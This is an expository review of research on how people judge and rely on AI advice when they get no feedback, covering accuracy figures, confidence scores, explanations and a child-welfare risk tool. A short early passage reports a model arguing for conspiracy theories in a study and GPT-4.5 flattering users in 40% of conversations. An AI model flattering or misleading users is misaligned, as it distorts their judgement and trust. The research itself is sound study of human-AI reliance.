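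Trust in AI rose after both kinds of conversation, but it rose slightly more among the people the model had misled, by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale compared with 0.37. The misled group also rated the arguments as stronger. Participants had chosen theories they found at least partly believable, and Costello and colleagues suggest that a model arguing for the theory may have seemed more collaborative because it supported their judgement. This explanation sounds much like the agreement heuristic, although the conversations also differed in other ways, including how much new information they seemed to offer.

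However, very large changes in belief were more common when the model argued for the truth. Belief moved by at least 40 points in the intended direction for 16% of people when the model argued against the theory, and for 7% when it argued for it. When the researchers told people that the model had misled them and had it rebut its own false claims, belief fell by 19 points and ended up lower than before the experiment. As in Jones and colleagues' experiments, people responded to evidence of error when somebody gave it to them.

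### How far the result carries over

The finding that the students failed to identify a bad assistant without feedback is fairly well established, since Experiment 3 repeated it with random assignment and different final questions. But both experiments came from one laboratory and used students from the same university. Experiment 4 tested older and more varied adults, but all of them received feedback, so it doesn't show whether such people could identify a bad assistant without it.

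An assistant that is always wrong is also unrealistic. The one most like an ordinary unreliable assistant was right half the time, and only Experiment 2 tested it without feedback. Real assistants usually make mistakes without being instructed to, and they may hedge when unsure, which would give users a clue that these students never had. On the other hand, the students knew the assistant might be wrong and answered every question themselves before getting its advice. People who go straight to an assistant have less to compare its answer with.

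OpenAI has since withdrawn GPT-4.5, and later models argue differently. On the questions that all the experiments shared, GPT-4.5 flattered people in 40% of conversations and GPT-5 in only 8%. Students were more likely to be persuaded when the assistant's opening message flattered them, although the experiments did not randomize flattery. GPT-5 was still very persuasive and never gave up a position in 702 conversations, so there is no obvious reason to think that people would find it easier to detect unreliability than with GPT-4.5.

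Five short conversations in one sitting also can't show what happens over months of use. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a qualitative study, describes users who gradually learn how far to trust an assistant by acting on its answers, considering how things turned out and adjusting their trust. This is plausible for recipes or computer code, which people can try the same day. Jones and colleagues' experiments gave either complete feedback or none, so they don't show how much people can learn from the partial, unreliable signs of error they get in everyday life.

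## Does an accuracy figure correct reliance?

People often can't get feedback on every case, but a developer can easily test a model once on old cases and display its overall accuracy next to every prediction. If people then relied on the model about as much as they should, the lack of feedback would matter much less.

### When people learn how accurate the model was

Lu and Yin tested this in their second experiment, with 466 people. After 20 speed dates, each participant learned that their model had been right on either 50% or 80% of them. The dates were the same as in the first experiment, and the researchers again scripted the models' predictions. Participants did not learn which predictions were right or how well they had done themselves.

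| Accuracy shown | Agrees with the majority | Right where the majority is right | Right where the majority is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 of 20 | 7 of 14 | 3 of 6 |
| 50% | 16 of 20 | 10 of 14 | 0 of 6 |
| 80% | 10 of 20 | 10 of 14 | 6 of 6 |
| 80% | 16 of 20 | 13 of 14 | 3 of 6 |

The model in the second row repeats all six of the majority's mistakes and makes four others. Someone who judged the models by agreement alone would rate it as highly as the model in the bottom row.

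The accuracy figure largely prevented this mistake. On the last 10 dates, people shown an accuracy figure of 80% relied on the model more than people shown 50%, by 0.39 standard deviations for the agreement fraction and 0.32 for the switch fraction. How often the model had agreed with them made no significant difference to their reliance overall. The experiment could have missed a small effect, because the planned agreement rates differed by only 30 percentage points, compared with 60 between the extremes in the first experiment.

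Among people who saw an accuracy figure of 80%, those who had agreed with the model more often may even have relied on it less, but this drop was not significant on its own (p = 0.166). Among people who saw 50%, agreement had little effect on the switch fraction. The difference between these two patterns was statistically significant (p = 0.029).

Lu and Yin conjecture that people who had often disagreed with an accurate model began to doubt themselves. This would be a sensible inference. Once a person knows the model's accuracy *q*, she can turn the agreement formula round and solve for her own accuracy:

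*p* = (*A* − (1 − *q*)) / (2*q* − 1).

If the model is right 80% of the time and agrees with her on half of the dates, her accuracy, *p*, is (0.5 − 0.2) / 0.6, or 50%, which is no better than guessing. If it agrees with her on 80% of them, *p* is 100%. She has much more reason to defer to the model in the first case. When the model's accuracy, *q*, is 50%, the formula is undefined, because agreement with a model that does no better than guessing gives no information about her own accuracy. Agreement should then make no difference to how much she relies on the model, which is roughly what happened.

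The inference would still have misled these participants, because the majority answer was right on 70% of the dates in every group. The formula assumes independent errors, but the researchers scripted errors that were not independent. The researchers did not ask participants in this experiment how accurate they thought they were, so the explanation is a guess.

Another problem was that the accuracy figure described dates people felt sure about, but participants applied it to 10 dates people felt unsure about. All four models made identical predictions for those 10, so participants who saw 80% and those who saw 50% treated the same advice differently because of a score on other dates.

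### Stated and observed accuracy

Users may see two kinds of accuracy figure. A model's stated accuracy is the share of predictions it got right on held-out data, which its developers kept back from training. Its observed accuracy is the share it got right on cases the user has worked through. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) compared the effects of the two in three experiments that used speed-dating data.

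In the first, 1,994 people predicted the outcomes of 40 dates with a model's help. Some got no accuracy figure, while others read that the model had been right on 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of "a large data set". These claims were true because the researchers had built four models with those accuracies on 500 held-out cases. All four made the same predictions for the 40 dates, so any difference in reliance came from the stated figure.

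People who read that the model was 90% or 95% accurate relied on it more than the others did, and the stated accuracy accounted for about 6% of the variation in switch fractions. People who got no figure behaved much like those who read 60% or 70%, so they don't seem to have assumed that the model was nearly always right.

Some participants earned 10 cents for each correct answer, but this had no detectable effect on how often they followed the model, perhaps because everyone had to answer before seeing the prediction.

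After 20 dates, participants learned their own score and the model's, which was 80% for everyone. From then on, the model's stated accuracy accounted for only 1.4% of the variation in switch fractions. The agreement fraction rose in all ten groups, even among people who had read that the model was 95% accurate and then saw it score 80%, most likely because people compared the model with themselves. Only 68 of the 1,994 participants had scored at least as well as the model.

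Even so, people probably relied on the model too little. When two parties answer the same yes/no questions, the one with the higher score must be right in most of their disagreements. Almost everyone would therefore have scored higher on the first 20 dates by switching to the model's answer whenever they disagreed with it. The average switch fraction stayed below 60% in every group, before and after people saw the scores.

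The second experiment, with 757 people, compared stated accuracies of 60% and 90%. The stated figure still affected reliance after people saw the model score 100% on the first 20 dates, but had no detectable effect after they saw it score 55%.

In the third experiment, 1,042 people read that the model was 50% or 90% accurate and then saw it score 55%, 80% or 100%. Whichever figure they had read, people who saw a higher score relied on the model more over the next 20 dates, although everyone got the same predictions for those dates. This time the stated figure affected reliance even after a score of 55%, perhaps because the two stated figures were further apart than before.

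In *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, Rechkemmer and Yin (2022) added a third kind of information, the model's confidence in each prediction. Their 1,224 participants read that a model was 60% or 90% accurate, and saw it score 55% or 95% on the first 20 dates. Its confidence stayed either between 50% and 80% or between 80% and 100%. The table shows, in standard deviations, how much the higher level of each figure raised belief, reliance and trust over the next 20 dates.

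| Higher figure | Belief that predictions were right | Switch fraction | Self-reported trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed accuracy | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Stated accuracy | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.10, uncertain |
| Model's confidence | 0.56 | No clear effect | No clear effect |

Observed accuracy had by far the largest effect on what people did. Stated accuracy raised the switch fraction mainly among people who had seen the model score well.

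Over the next 20 dates, all the models again gave the same yes/no predictions, and 16 of the 20 (80%) were right. On their own, participants were right on about 63% of those dates. Seeing a score of 55% for the first 20 dates therefore increased people's under-reliance, as they rejected more advice that would, on the whole, have helped them.

### Why a true figure can mislead

An accuracy score on 20 cases is a rough estimate, even when calculated correctly. If a model gets 16 of 20 right, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 20), or about 9 percentage points. The Wilson method, which suits small samples, gives a 95% confidence interval of 58% to 92%. A model with a true accuracy of 60% would get 16 or more right in about 5% of sets of 20, and one with a true accuracy of 90% would get 16 or fewer right in about 13% of them. With 160 right out of 200, the interval narrows to 74% to 85%.

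Participants in the first of Yin and colleagues' experiments seem to have given their 20 cases too much weight. Suppose those cases were a random sample from the same population as the 500 held-out cases. A model that was right on 450 of the 500 and 16 of the 20 has a combined accuracy of 90% (466 of 520). A model that was right on 300 of the 500 and 16 of the 20 has a combined accuracy of 61% (316 of 520). The two models should look almost as different after the 20 cases as before, but participants treated them much more alike.

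Discounting the stated accuracy would make sense if the new cases seemed different from the ones used to test the model. If a model with a stated accuracy of 90% gets only 11 of 20 new cases right, that is a good reason to suspect a difference, since chance alone would produce a score that low less than once in 10,000 tries. A score of 16 out of 20 is not a good reason to suspect one. Yin and colleagues warn that people may lose trust in an accurate model because it does badly on the first few cases they see.

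Testing a model on more cases makes its accuracy figure more precise, but an average can still hide a serious weakness. Suppose a model is right on 95% of common cases, which make up 90% of the total, and on 45% of rare cases, which make up the other 10%. Its overall accuracy is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.45, or 90%. Suppose also that a user working alone is right on 75% of both kinds of case. The table shows how many of 1,000 yes/no cases she would get right under three policies.

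| Policy | Common cases (900) | Rare cases (100) | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always use her own answer | 675 | 75 | 750 |
| Always follow the model | 855 | 45 | 900 |
| Follow the model on common cases only | 855 | 75 | 930 |

If she knows only that the model is 90% accurate, she should follow it every time, and she will do much better overall than she would alone. But she will also get 30 more of the rare cases wrong. In admissions, these might be applicants with foreign qualifications, who would be worse off under a policy that improved the university's decisions on average.

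She would struggle to discover the weakness from a small sample. A random set of 20 cases contains two rare ones on average, and about 12% of such sets contain none.

Accuracy can also depend on which answer the model gives. Von Felten and colleagues describe a breast cancer test that detects 80% of cancers and correctly clears 90% of women without cancer. If 1% of 10,000 women have cancer, the test will find 80 of the 100 cancers and wrongly flag 990 of the other 9,900 women. It is right for about 90% of the women (8,990), but only about 7% of its positive results are right (80 of 1,070).

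People often misread accuracy figures because of base-rate neglect, the tendency to give too little weight to how common something is. A doctor who knows only that a test is 90% accurate may believe nearly every positive result. If 1% of patients have the condition, a useless test that cleared everybody would be right 99% of the time. The Texas admissions model's accuracy was unimpressive for the same reason.

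### When the cases change

A model's accuracy can change even if the model stays the same. If the rare cases in the earlier example grew from 10% to 40% of the total, accuracy would fall from 90% to 75%. Researchers call this covariate shift, meaning that the mix of cases changes but the relationship between a case's features and its outcome does not. Chiang and Yin (2021), in *You'd Better Stop!*, studied how people rely on models under covariate shift. *To Err Is AI!* (2024) argues that users commonly need advice on cases from unknown distributions, so the problem is not confined to unusual events such as epidemics.

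Accuracy measured on admitted students may not hold for the applicants a university rejects. In the speed-dating experiments, the researchers could give participants an accuracy figure because they knew the outcome of every date, but an admissions office could not calculate one for all its applicants.

Von Felten and colleagues give an example in which accuracy figures rank two models in the wrong order. They trained both models to diagnose the common cold, influenza or dengue fever from symptoms. One model's training data contained equal numbers of cases of each disease. About 90% of the cases in the other's were dengue, as might happen if a hospital collected the data during an outbreak. Researchers call this uneven mix class imbalance.

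The unbalanced model scored 95.0% on its training data and the balanced one 82.8%. On new cases with equal numbers of each disease, the unbalanced model scored 73.2% and the balanced one 81.9%. Careful developers do not rely on training scores, but the unbalanced model would probably have looked just as good on held-out data from the same outbreak.

In a judge-advisor study, 46 people diagnosed 60 fictitious patients with each model's help. The researchers chose cases so that each model was right on exactly half, and told participants that dengue was very rare in Europe.

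| Model | Right advice adopted | Wrong advice resisted |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 55% | 58% |
| Unbalanced | 12% | 75% |

Both models were 50% accurate on these cases, so an accuracy figure could not have helped people tell them apart. People still could, probably because one model kept diagnosing a disease that they knew to be rare. The students in Jones and colleagues' study had no such pattern to notice, which may be why they could not identify a bad assistant without feedback.

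However, participants responded by rejecting nearly all of the unbalanced model's advice, including the half that was right. This may have been reasonable given what they knew. To show 30 correct predictions from a model that favoured dengue, the researchers probably had to include far more dengue patients than the description of the disease suggested.

The unbalanced model also seems to have changed people's own judgement. As they worked with it, they became more likely to diagnose dengue even before seeing its advice, whereas with the balanced model they became less likely to. Someone who picks up a model's errors will agree with it more often over time, so it will look increasingly accurate to them if they judge it by agreement. This evidence is tentative because the study was small and the researchers decided to analyse changes over time only after registering their original plan.

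Yin and colleagues suggest giving users a model's accuracy along with a summary of the data used to train and test it. This could help people judge whether the accuracy figure applies to their own cases. But an admissions officer would still need to know which differences between that data and their applicants matter, and even the model's developers may find that hard to judge.

### From one task to another

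Conversational assistants make it even harder to know what an accuracy figure covers, because people use the same assistant for very different tasks. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) tested whether people carry their beliefs about an assistant's accuracy from one task to the next.

The researchers asked 240 people to check sentences for grammatical errors, plan a day's travel and answer questions about pictures. The three tasks came in random order, with 10 cases in each. People believed they had the same AI assistant throughout, but the researchers had scripted its answers to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures. For each case, people either answered themselves or let the assistant answer, then saw the correct answer and estimated the assistant's chance of being right on the next case.

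People carried part of their estimate of the assistant's accuracy from one task to the next. Those who ended one task with an estimate 10 points higher began the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher. At that rate, someone who finished the picture questions thinking the assistant was 90% accurate would begin the next task with an estimate 18 to 24 points higher than someone who finished the grammar task thinking it was 30% accurate.

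Part of this link could come from lasting differences in people's attitudes to AI, since an optimist would give high estimates in every task. The statistical model adjusted for such differences, but may not have removed their effect completely.

Biswas and colleagues treat a complete reset of expectations between unrelated tasks as the rational standard, which seems too strict. A person who has never used an assistant for travel planning can reasonably take its mistakes on grammar tasks as weak evidence that it is a poor system in general. How much she should adjust her expectations depends on how strongly an assistant's abilities in different tasks are correlated, which participants had no way of knowing. The result does show that experience with one task can substantially raise or lower expectations of another.

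Within each task, people adjusted their estimates in the right direction, but only about half as much as Bayes' rule required. Suppose a user thinks an assistant is 80% accurate, and is as sure of this as if she had seen it get 8 of 10 cases right. If it gets the next case wrong, she should lower her estimate to 8 out of 11, or about 73%. If she adjusted half as much, she would lower it only to about 76%.

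This seems to conflict with the speed-dating experiments, where people gave too much weight to a score based on 20 cases. The results may differ because a summary such as "55% correct" is easy to notice and remember, while separate successes and failures are harder to add up. No experiment described here compared the two directly, but if this explanation is right, people may give too much weight to a single figure and too little to the individual cases behind it.

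People in Biswas and colleagues' experiment saw the right answer after every case, so they could correct a mistaken expectation. Someone who gets no feedback may keep one indefinitely. If she reads that an assistant scored 90% on questions about pictures, she may expect it to be good at grammar too, and could go on accepting its grammar corrections without finding out that most are wrong.

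## Can confidence scores and explanations replace feedback?

Users can't tell from an accuracy figure which of an assistant's grammar corrections are wrong, but many models can also provide information about each case. A confidence score is the model's estimate of the chance that its prediction is right, and an explanation describes why the model made that prediction. If people could use these to tell right predictions from wrong ones, a lack of feedback would do much less harm.

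### When a confidence score helps

A model's confidence score should be calibrated, and so should a person's own confidence. The person also needs to know some things the model doesn't, or there will be no cases where she should overrule it.

Suppose an admissions officer and a model both assess 100 applicants, half from local schools and half from abroad. The model is right on 90% of the local applicants and 60% of those from abroad. The officer knows foreign school systems well, so she is right on 80% of the applicants from abroad, but on only 70% of the local ones. Both are calibrated, meaning their confidence matches how often they are right.

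| Policy | Local (50) | Abroad (50) | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer alone | 35 | 40 | 75 |
| Always follow the model | 45 | 30 | 75 |
| Follow whichever is more confident | 45 | 40 | 85 |

Let *h* be the officer's chance of being right on a given file and *m* the model's. Following whichever is more confident gives a chance of max(*h*, *m*). Averaged over all files, this is at least as high as the officer's accuracy and the model's, and it is higher than both only if each is more confident than the other on some files. Unlike the agreement formula, this doesn't require their errors to be independent.

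If the officer were right on only 55% of the applicants from abroad, the model's confidence score would be higher than her accuracy on every file, and she could do no better than always follow the model. If the model showed 90% on every file, she would also always follow it, and would be back to 75 right answers. If she wrongly believed that she was right 95% of the time, she would ignore the model.

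In an early experiment, *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) tested calibrated confidence scores on people who knew little that the model didn't. They asked 72 people to predict from census data whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. In each of 40 cases, participants made their own prediction and then chose between it and the model's. Half of them saw a confidence score, expressed as how many times out of 10 the model was right about similar people. The researchers had checked that these scores were well calibrated, and they drew equal numbers of cases from each 10-point band of confidence between 50% and 100%.

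People who saw the model's confidence scores relied on it more when the score was above 80%, even if they had to choose before seeing its prediction. Below 80%, the scores made little difference. People who saw no scores relied on the model about equally at every confidence level.

The scores therefore made participants' reliance on the model more appropriate, but did not make their final predictions detectably more accurate. On their own, participants were right 65% of the time and the model 75%, and the model was more accurate on average in every confidence band. Cases that were hard for the model were also hard for people, so participants had no better answer of their own to use. When the model was confident, they seldom disagreed with it anyway.

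Zhang and colleagues tried to give some participants an advantage over the model by withholding marital status, the most important fact, from it. But the model without marital status was still 83% accurate on test data, compared with 84% for the full model, so the advantage was tiny. Each combination of conditions also had only nine participants, so the experiment could have missed a modest gain in accuracy.

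### Whether anyone can check the score

Participants in that experiment learned after every case whether the model had been right, so they could see that its confidence scores were informative. People without feedback cannot check this, and in Rechkemmer and Yin's experiment, higher scores alone did not clearly increase reliance.

Developers also can't check calibration on cases whose outcomes nobody observes. Scores from any of the ten models that Schoeffer and colleagues trained on coma patients could have given doctors a precise-looking chance of recovery. When the models disagreed about patients whose treatment had stopped, nobody could have known which score to believe.

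Benk and Sokol (2026) argue in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* that calibrating people's trust assumes someone can judge whether the AI's answers are correct, and for many real decisions no one can. For the Texas admissions model, a calibrated score of 90% would have meant a 90% chance that the committee would agree, not a 90% chance that the student would do well.

A user can still run a rough check by comparing how often she agrees with the model at different levels of confidence. Suppose she is right 70% of the time and her errors are independent of the model's. If the model's scores are calibrated, she should agree with it on 66% of the cases where it reports 90% confidence and on 54% of those where it reports 60%. If the scores are meaningless, the two rates should be the same. She would need about 130 cases at each confidence level for the 12-point difference to be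 twice its standard error. The check fails when the same misleading files make both her and the model confident, because agreement will then rise with the score even though accuracy doesn't.

### Language models that state their own confidence

Developers can calculate a confidence score for a conversational assistant's answer from the probabilities the model assigned to the words in it, or from how much the answer varies when they repeat the question. The simplest method is to prompt the model for a score, but that score is often unreliable.

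*Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) tested a model in situations where it should have been uncertain. The model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of cases when it used words and in 80% when it gave a number. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) found that models' average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy. One of them, Gemma-3-4B, answered only 16% of the questions correctly. Its stated confidence was off by 78 points on average, and a score based on word probabilities was off by 50.

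If a model overstated its confidence by the same amount every time, users could learn to subtract that amount. A score that is equally high for right and wrong answers is worse, and *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) found roughly that. The stated confidence depended on which answer the model had committed to, but hardly at all on whether that answer was true. The study tested Gemma-3-4B and Qwen2.5-3B, which are small models, and the leading assistants may do better.

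Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested whether people benefit from seeing confidence scores. They gave 192 people without medical jobs eight difficult medical questions with answers GPT-4o-mini had written in advance, four right and four wrong. Participants could follow links or search the web before deciding, and the researchers describe no feedback on accuracy during the task. One group saw no scores. The others saw a bar with one score for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each step of the reasoning, or shading that was darker on words the model was less sure of.

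| Display | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Final answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No scores | 83% | 52% | 66% |
| One score for the answer | 77% | 55% | 62% |
| A score for each step | 82% | 52% | 65% |
| Shaded words | 89% | 57% | 65% |

None of the displays significantly changed accuracy. Shading, which was meant to show people where the model might be wrong, made them agree with the model more often overall. The step-by-step diagram didn't affect agreement, but people who saw it searched the web less often and followed links on 32% of questions, compared with 56% for people who saw no scores. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram was clear enough for people to think they could judge the answer without looking elsewhere.

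That would be a sensible way to save time if the scores were good. The researchers wanted to test the scores that current methods produce, so they didn't select them for quality, and these scores often stay high when the answer is wrong. The study is therefore good evidence about today's scores but doesn't show what calibrated ones could achieve. It also can't show whose minds the model's answers changed, because participants saw those answers before giving their own.

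Words can work better than numbers, but the exact wording matters. According to Villavicencio and colleagues, Kim and colleagues (2024) found that "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers, while an impersonal statement of uncertainty was less effective. Steyvers and colleagues, in a study described by UC Irvine (2025), found that people were more confident in an answer when the model's wording conveyed more confidence. Steyvers argues that users could judge answers better if the wording reflected the model's actual confidence. However, people were also more confident in longer explanations, even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate.

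Visual cues have had mixed results. In *Highlight All the Phrases* (Do, Ostrand and colleagues, 2025), participants preferred and trusted a design that coloured every phrase by how likely it was to be factual, and they found answers easier to check than with no colouring. But people can like and trust a display that doesn't help them find errors. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) tested three measures, and highlighting uncertain text had the least effect on reliance. It also gave people a worse impression of the assistant. In general, the measures reduced reliance on right advice as well as wrong advice.

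### Explanations that don't expose mistakes

An explanation might seem more useful than a score, because a person can compare the factors the model used with what she knows. If a model values a flat by its floor area and number of bathrooms, she can see that the estimate doesn't account for the motorway outside.

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) describes four experiments that tested this idea. In them, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York flats with a model's help. Some saw the formula the model used to combine two or eight facts about each flat (a "clear" model), while others saw only its predictions (a "black box"). All the models predicted the same prices, so any difference in people's behaviour had to come from how the models were presented.

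In the first experiment, people saw ten ordinary flats and then two unusual ones, such as a flat with three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The model's predictions for the unusual flats were badly wrong. People who saw the clear model that used two facts about each flat were better at guessing what it would predict, but they did not follow it significantly more closely when doing so would have helped. People who saw a clear model were also worse at correcting its large mistakes on the unusual flats. The second experiment, with prices closer to the American average, had similar results.

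The harm did not appear in the third experiment, where people estimated each price themselves before seeing the model. It also disappeared in the fourth when a message warned people that a flat was unusual. The researchers suggest that the model's details distracted people from the flat. This fits the effort account, since people who look at the flat first, or have a reason to look again, are more likely to notice anything odd. The message was possible only because somebody already knew which flats were unusual, and a user without feedback may have nobody to warn her.

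Other explanations make people more willing to accept whatever the model recommends. Bansal and colleagues, whose law school test data Guo and colleagues reanalysed, found this in *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (2021). *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports that explanations in that study raised acceptance of advice whether it was right or wrong. It also cites a meta-analysis in which AI assistance improved people's performance, but adding explanations to the predictions improved it no further.

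Newer experiments have found similar results. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people were right 49.8% of the time after seeing an AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation, although their confidence rose during the experiment. The researchers had told them that the AI was right about 76% of the time, so many probably relied on it too little, and the explanations did not fix that either. The sample was small, about 27 people judging by the test statistics. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), with about 200 participants, found that explaining a model's verdict or its uncertainty had no detectable effect on people's confidence or on how much they said they relied on the model.

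*The Role of Visualization in LLM-Assisted Knowledge Graph Systems* (2025) describes people using LinkQ, a tool in which a language model answers questions from a database and diagrams show how it did so. People often cited the diagrams and the model's explanations as reasons for believing wrong answers. The most likely cause was their favourite diagram, which showed what the model was doing at each step. It could show the steps accurately without giving any evidence that they led to the right answer.

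### Showing the parts of a prediction

Mishra and colleagues tested a different kind of transparency, in which people see how the model judged each type of data separately. They asked 240 people to decide whether the asking prices of 16 used cars were reasonable or too high. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 had judged each car three times, once from the photographs, once from the specifications and once from both. Everyone saw the combined judgement, and some also saw the two separate judgements, written explanations or both. The advice was right for 75% of the cars, but nobody learned during the task whether it was right.

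| Display | Right advice followed | Wrong advice overridden | Final answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined judgement only | 68% | 44% | 61.8% |
| With separate judgements | 72% | 36% | 63.1% |
| With an explanation | 72% | 40% | 63.9% |
| With both | 77% | 35% | 66.9% |

Final accuracy rose by about 5 points from the top row to the bottom row, a statistically significant difference. But it rose because people followed the advice more often, and the advice was usually right. They gained about 7 points by following correct advice more often and lost about 2 by overriding wrong advice less often. If an AI were right less than about 47% of the time, the same change in behaviour would make people's decisions worse.

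Even in the bottom row, people scored below the 75% they would have reached by always following the AI. They relied on it too little overall, so an interface would help just by making them follow the AI's advice more often. To beat 75%, they would have had to tell correct advice from incorrect advice, and there is no sign that they got better at this.

Across the groups with and without explanations, separate judgements raised accuracy by about 2 points, which was not statistically significant, but significantly reduced how often people overrode wrong advice, from 42% to 36%. Explanations raised accuracy by about 3 points, which was just significant on the one-sided test the researchers had planned, and had no detectable effect on how often people overrode wrong advice.

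For cars on which the separate judgements agreed, showing them led people to follow right advice 80% of the time instead of 71%, but to override wrong advice only 25% of the time instead of 37.5%. When the judgements conflicted, showing them made almost no difference. Mishra and colleagues had expected them to help most in those cases, because a conflict might warn people to look more closely.

People seem to have used a version of the agreement heuristic, counting the AI's agreement with itself. Two independent appraisers who agree are more likely to be right than one alone, but here the same model made both judgements, so they could easily share its mistakes. The researchers had also chosen the cars so that the advice was right equally often whether or not the judgements agreed. People couldn't learn this without feedback, and outside the experiment agreement might well be a useful sign.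 The mistake was reasonable, but it shows how a display can make advice more persuasive without providing any evidence that it is right.

### Agreeing with the reasons

When a model explains its answer, people can agree with the answer, the reasons or both. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) tested which kind of agreement matters more by asking 121 people to choose between three AI advisors on eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to attend a friend's birthday or prepare for a work presentation. A questionnaire first measured what each person valued most. The first advisor recommended the option that fitted those values and gave reasons based on them. The second recommended the same option for other reasons. The third appealed to the person's values but recommended the opposite option, for instance telling someone who valued caring for others to stay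 at home because caring for a friend also means not exhausting yourself.

People chose the third advisor, the one that recommended the "wrong" option, 40% of the time, compared with 31% for the first and 29% for the second. This seems to count against a simple agreement heuristic, but Park and colleagues never asked people what they would do themselves. Someone who values friendship over achievement might still stay at home to prepare, and would then have agreed with the third advisor on both counts.

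When people could choose an advisor for new tasks without seeing its advice first, those who picked one also showed no significant preference among the three. People declined to pick any advisor 12% of the time when it would only be consulted, 27% when it would draft a message and 38% when it would act for them.

These dilemmas have no right answers, so the experiment can't show whether shared reasons lead people to follow wrong advice. Park and colleagues cite earlier evidence that people look less closely at an AI's reasoning when they agree with its conclusion. If so, explanations are least likely to help users notice mistakes they share with the model, which users also can't catch by comparing their answers with the model's.

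### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

Defenders of explanations can reply that most of these experiments tested the wrong kind. According to Mishra and colleagues, Fok and Weld argue in *In Search of Verifiability* (2024) that an explanation is most useful when it lets people confirm or reject the answer. A chart of how much each fact contributed to a predicted income doesn't do this, and Zhang and colleagues found no sign that such charts helped the nine people who saw them. The explanations of car prices mostly described how the AI had reached its judgement, without adding evidence about the car.

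By contrast, the coloured paths in Vasconcelos and colleagues' maze experiment let people see at once when a suggestion was wrong, and nobody followed a wrong one. On the effort account, a good explanation makes a check easier and more likely to find a mistake. A quotation from the relevant tax rule is therefore a better explanation than a paragraph of confident reasoning, if the user can look the rule up.

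Some other evidence supports this reply. Mishra and colleagues cite an experiment in which inconsistencies within an explanation made people rely less on wrong answers in particular. In the study of medical questions, some participants said they noticed the AI's mistakes because of broken links. Explanations can also help when people can't check them in this way. Schemmer and colleagues found that showing people which facts mattered most led them to follow right advice more often, without making them override wrong advice less often.

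Quick verification is most promising when the answer exists but the user lacks the time or knowledge to find it. It helps much less when the outcome lies in the future or nobody will ever observe it. If a model predicts that an applicant will struggle at university and cites a failed mathematics course, an admissions officer can check the transcript in seconds and may find that the model misread it. If the model read it correctly, she still doesn't know whether the applicant would have struggled.

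## Do professionals judge models better when outcomes are late or missing?

Most of the experiments described so far used students or people recruited online, who had little at stake and often knew little about the task. Professionals know more, often have information the model lacks, and may have to answer for their mistakes. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) offers some evidence that these differences reduce over-reliance. Of the studies it collected, nine found automation bias and four did not. All four tested experts on tasks from their own work, while most of the nine tested online workers or gave experts unfamiliar tasks. The survey suggests incentives may explain much of the difference, because online workers try to finish as many tasks as they can. There are too few studies to show whether incentives or expertise protected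 people.

### Child-welfare workers and a faulty risk score

When someone reports possible child abuse or neglect to the hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a call worker decides whether the county should investigate. In August 2016 the county began showing workers a risk score between 1 and 20. Two models used administrative records to estimate the chance that a child would be placed outside the home and the chance of another call about the child. The worker saw the highest score that either model gave to any child in the case. If a child's placement score was 18 or more, the tool marked the call for mandatory investigation, and the worker needed a supervisor's approval to close it.

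The county later discovered that some scores had been wrong because database queries had returned zeros for some facts about families, including parts of their history with child-welfare services. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores workers saw with scores recalculated from the correct data. Most of the scores workers saw were right or nearly right, but some were far off. The analysis covered 11,802 calls from before and after the tool was introduced.

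Workers paid attention to the tool. Before it arrived, they sent investigators on 58% of the calls it would have marked as mandatory, and afterwards on 71%. But they followed it less often when it was wrong, sending investigators on 57% of the calls it marked as mandatory only because of the fault, compared with 66% of all the calls it marked as mandatory.

Workers were better at correcting for scores that were too low. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. Among calls where investigation should have been mandatory, they investigated roughly the same share however low the displayed score was.

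"Wrong" here means different from the score the model would have given with the right data. The comparison doesn't show whether the correct score was a good guide to the danger a child was in. Some evidence on this comes from investigators, who decide whether to open a case after visiting a family. For displayed scores between 11 and 15, investigators opened a case after more than half of the visits where the score had been too low, and after 15% of the others. The workers' extra caution therefore seems to have been worthwhile, although the evidence covers only families the county investigated and depends on another official's judgement.

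Besides the tool's output, the workers had the caller's account and could look up the family's records, which showed the correct history even when the tool had counted it as zero. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether workers who start when a tool is already in use would do as well.

Workers could have done this without noticing that a score was wrong. Suppose a worker reads the records, estimates the risk herself, and then moves her estimate part of the way towards the score. Her final estimate will be above a score that is too low and below one that is too high. De-Arteaga and colleagues say that workers might have detected the fault if the tool had displayed the data behind each score, which suggests that workers did not detect it.

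This protection works only against errors that the worker's own information can correct. If the model had used the right data but given too much weight to, say, a parent's old criminal record, looking up the record would only have shown her that the data was correct. She would have had to judge for herself how much the record mattered, and she could easily have made the same mistake.

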